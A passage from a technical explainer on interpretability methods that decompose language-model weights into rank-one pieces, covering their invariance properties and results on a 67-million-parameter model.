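| Stochastic | Exact sum, few rank-one pieces per input, safe random removal | Rotations the weights can absorb |
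| Adversarial | The same, plus safe worst-case removal and rarely needed pieces | Rotations the weights can absorb |

The last three rows follow from how rotating the residual stream changes the weights. The pieces rotate with their matrices, so they still have rank one and add up to the new weights, and removing them has the same effect on the output as before. More general invertible maps also preserve these properties, but they change the size of any error in the sum, which the methods also penalise. The choice of axes could still matter in practice if the optimiser depends on it, as Adam does. The methods also require a fixed network architecture, since a non-linear recoding of the activations would leave no weight matrices of the same form to split.

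Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied the adversarial version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces were in use at the end, and an average of 205 of them mattered at any one position in a text. Many were easy to interpret, and some had a recognisable function across several attention heads. They also used the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

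The pieces reproduce the model only approximately. When pieces were removed at random, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original had reached after 27% of its training. The output stayed fairly close to the original's when the search for harmful removals ran for 20 steps, but not when it ran for 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to removals would not be desirable, so it is unclear how much robustness is enough.

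Sparsity here means that few pieces matter for each input, whereas the count for ten bits required each variable to have few parents. A variable could have hundreds of parents over a whole dataset but depend on only three of them for any one input. The pieces are not low-level variables. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the numbers they compute from the activations can't all be separate coordinates, and an experimenter can't set each number independently. But the pieces can be removed one at a time and sorted into groups that do not overlap, so disjointness applies to parts of the mechanisms instead of to the variables.
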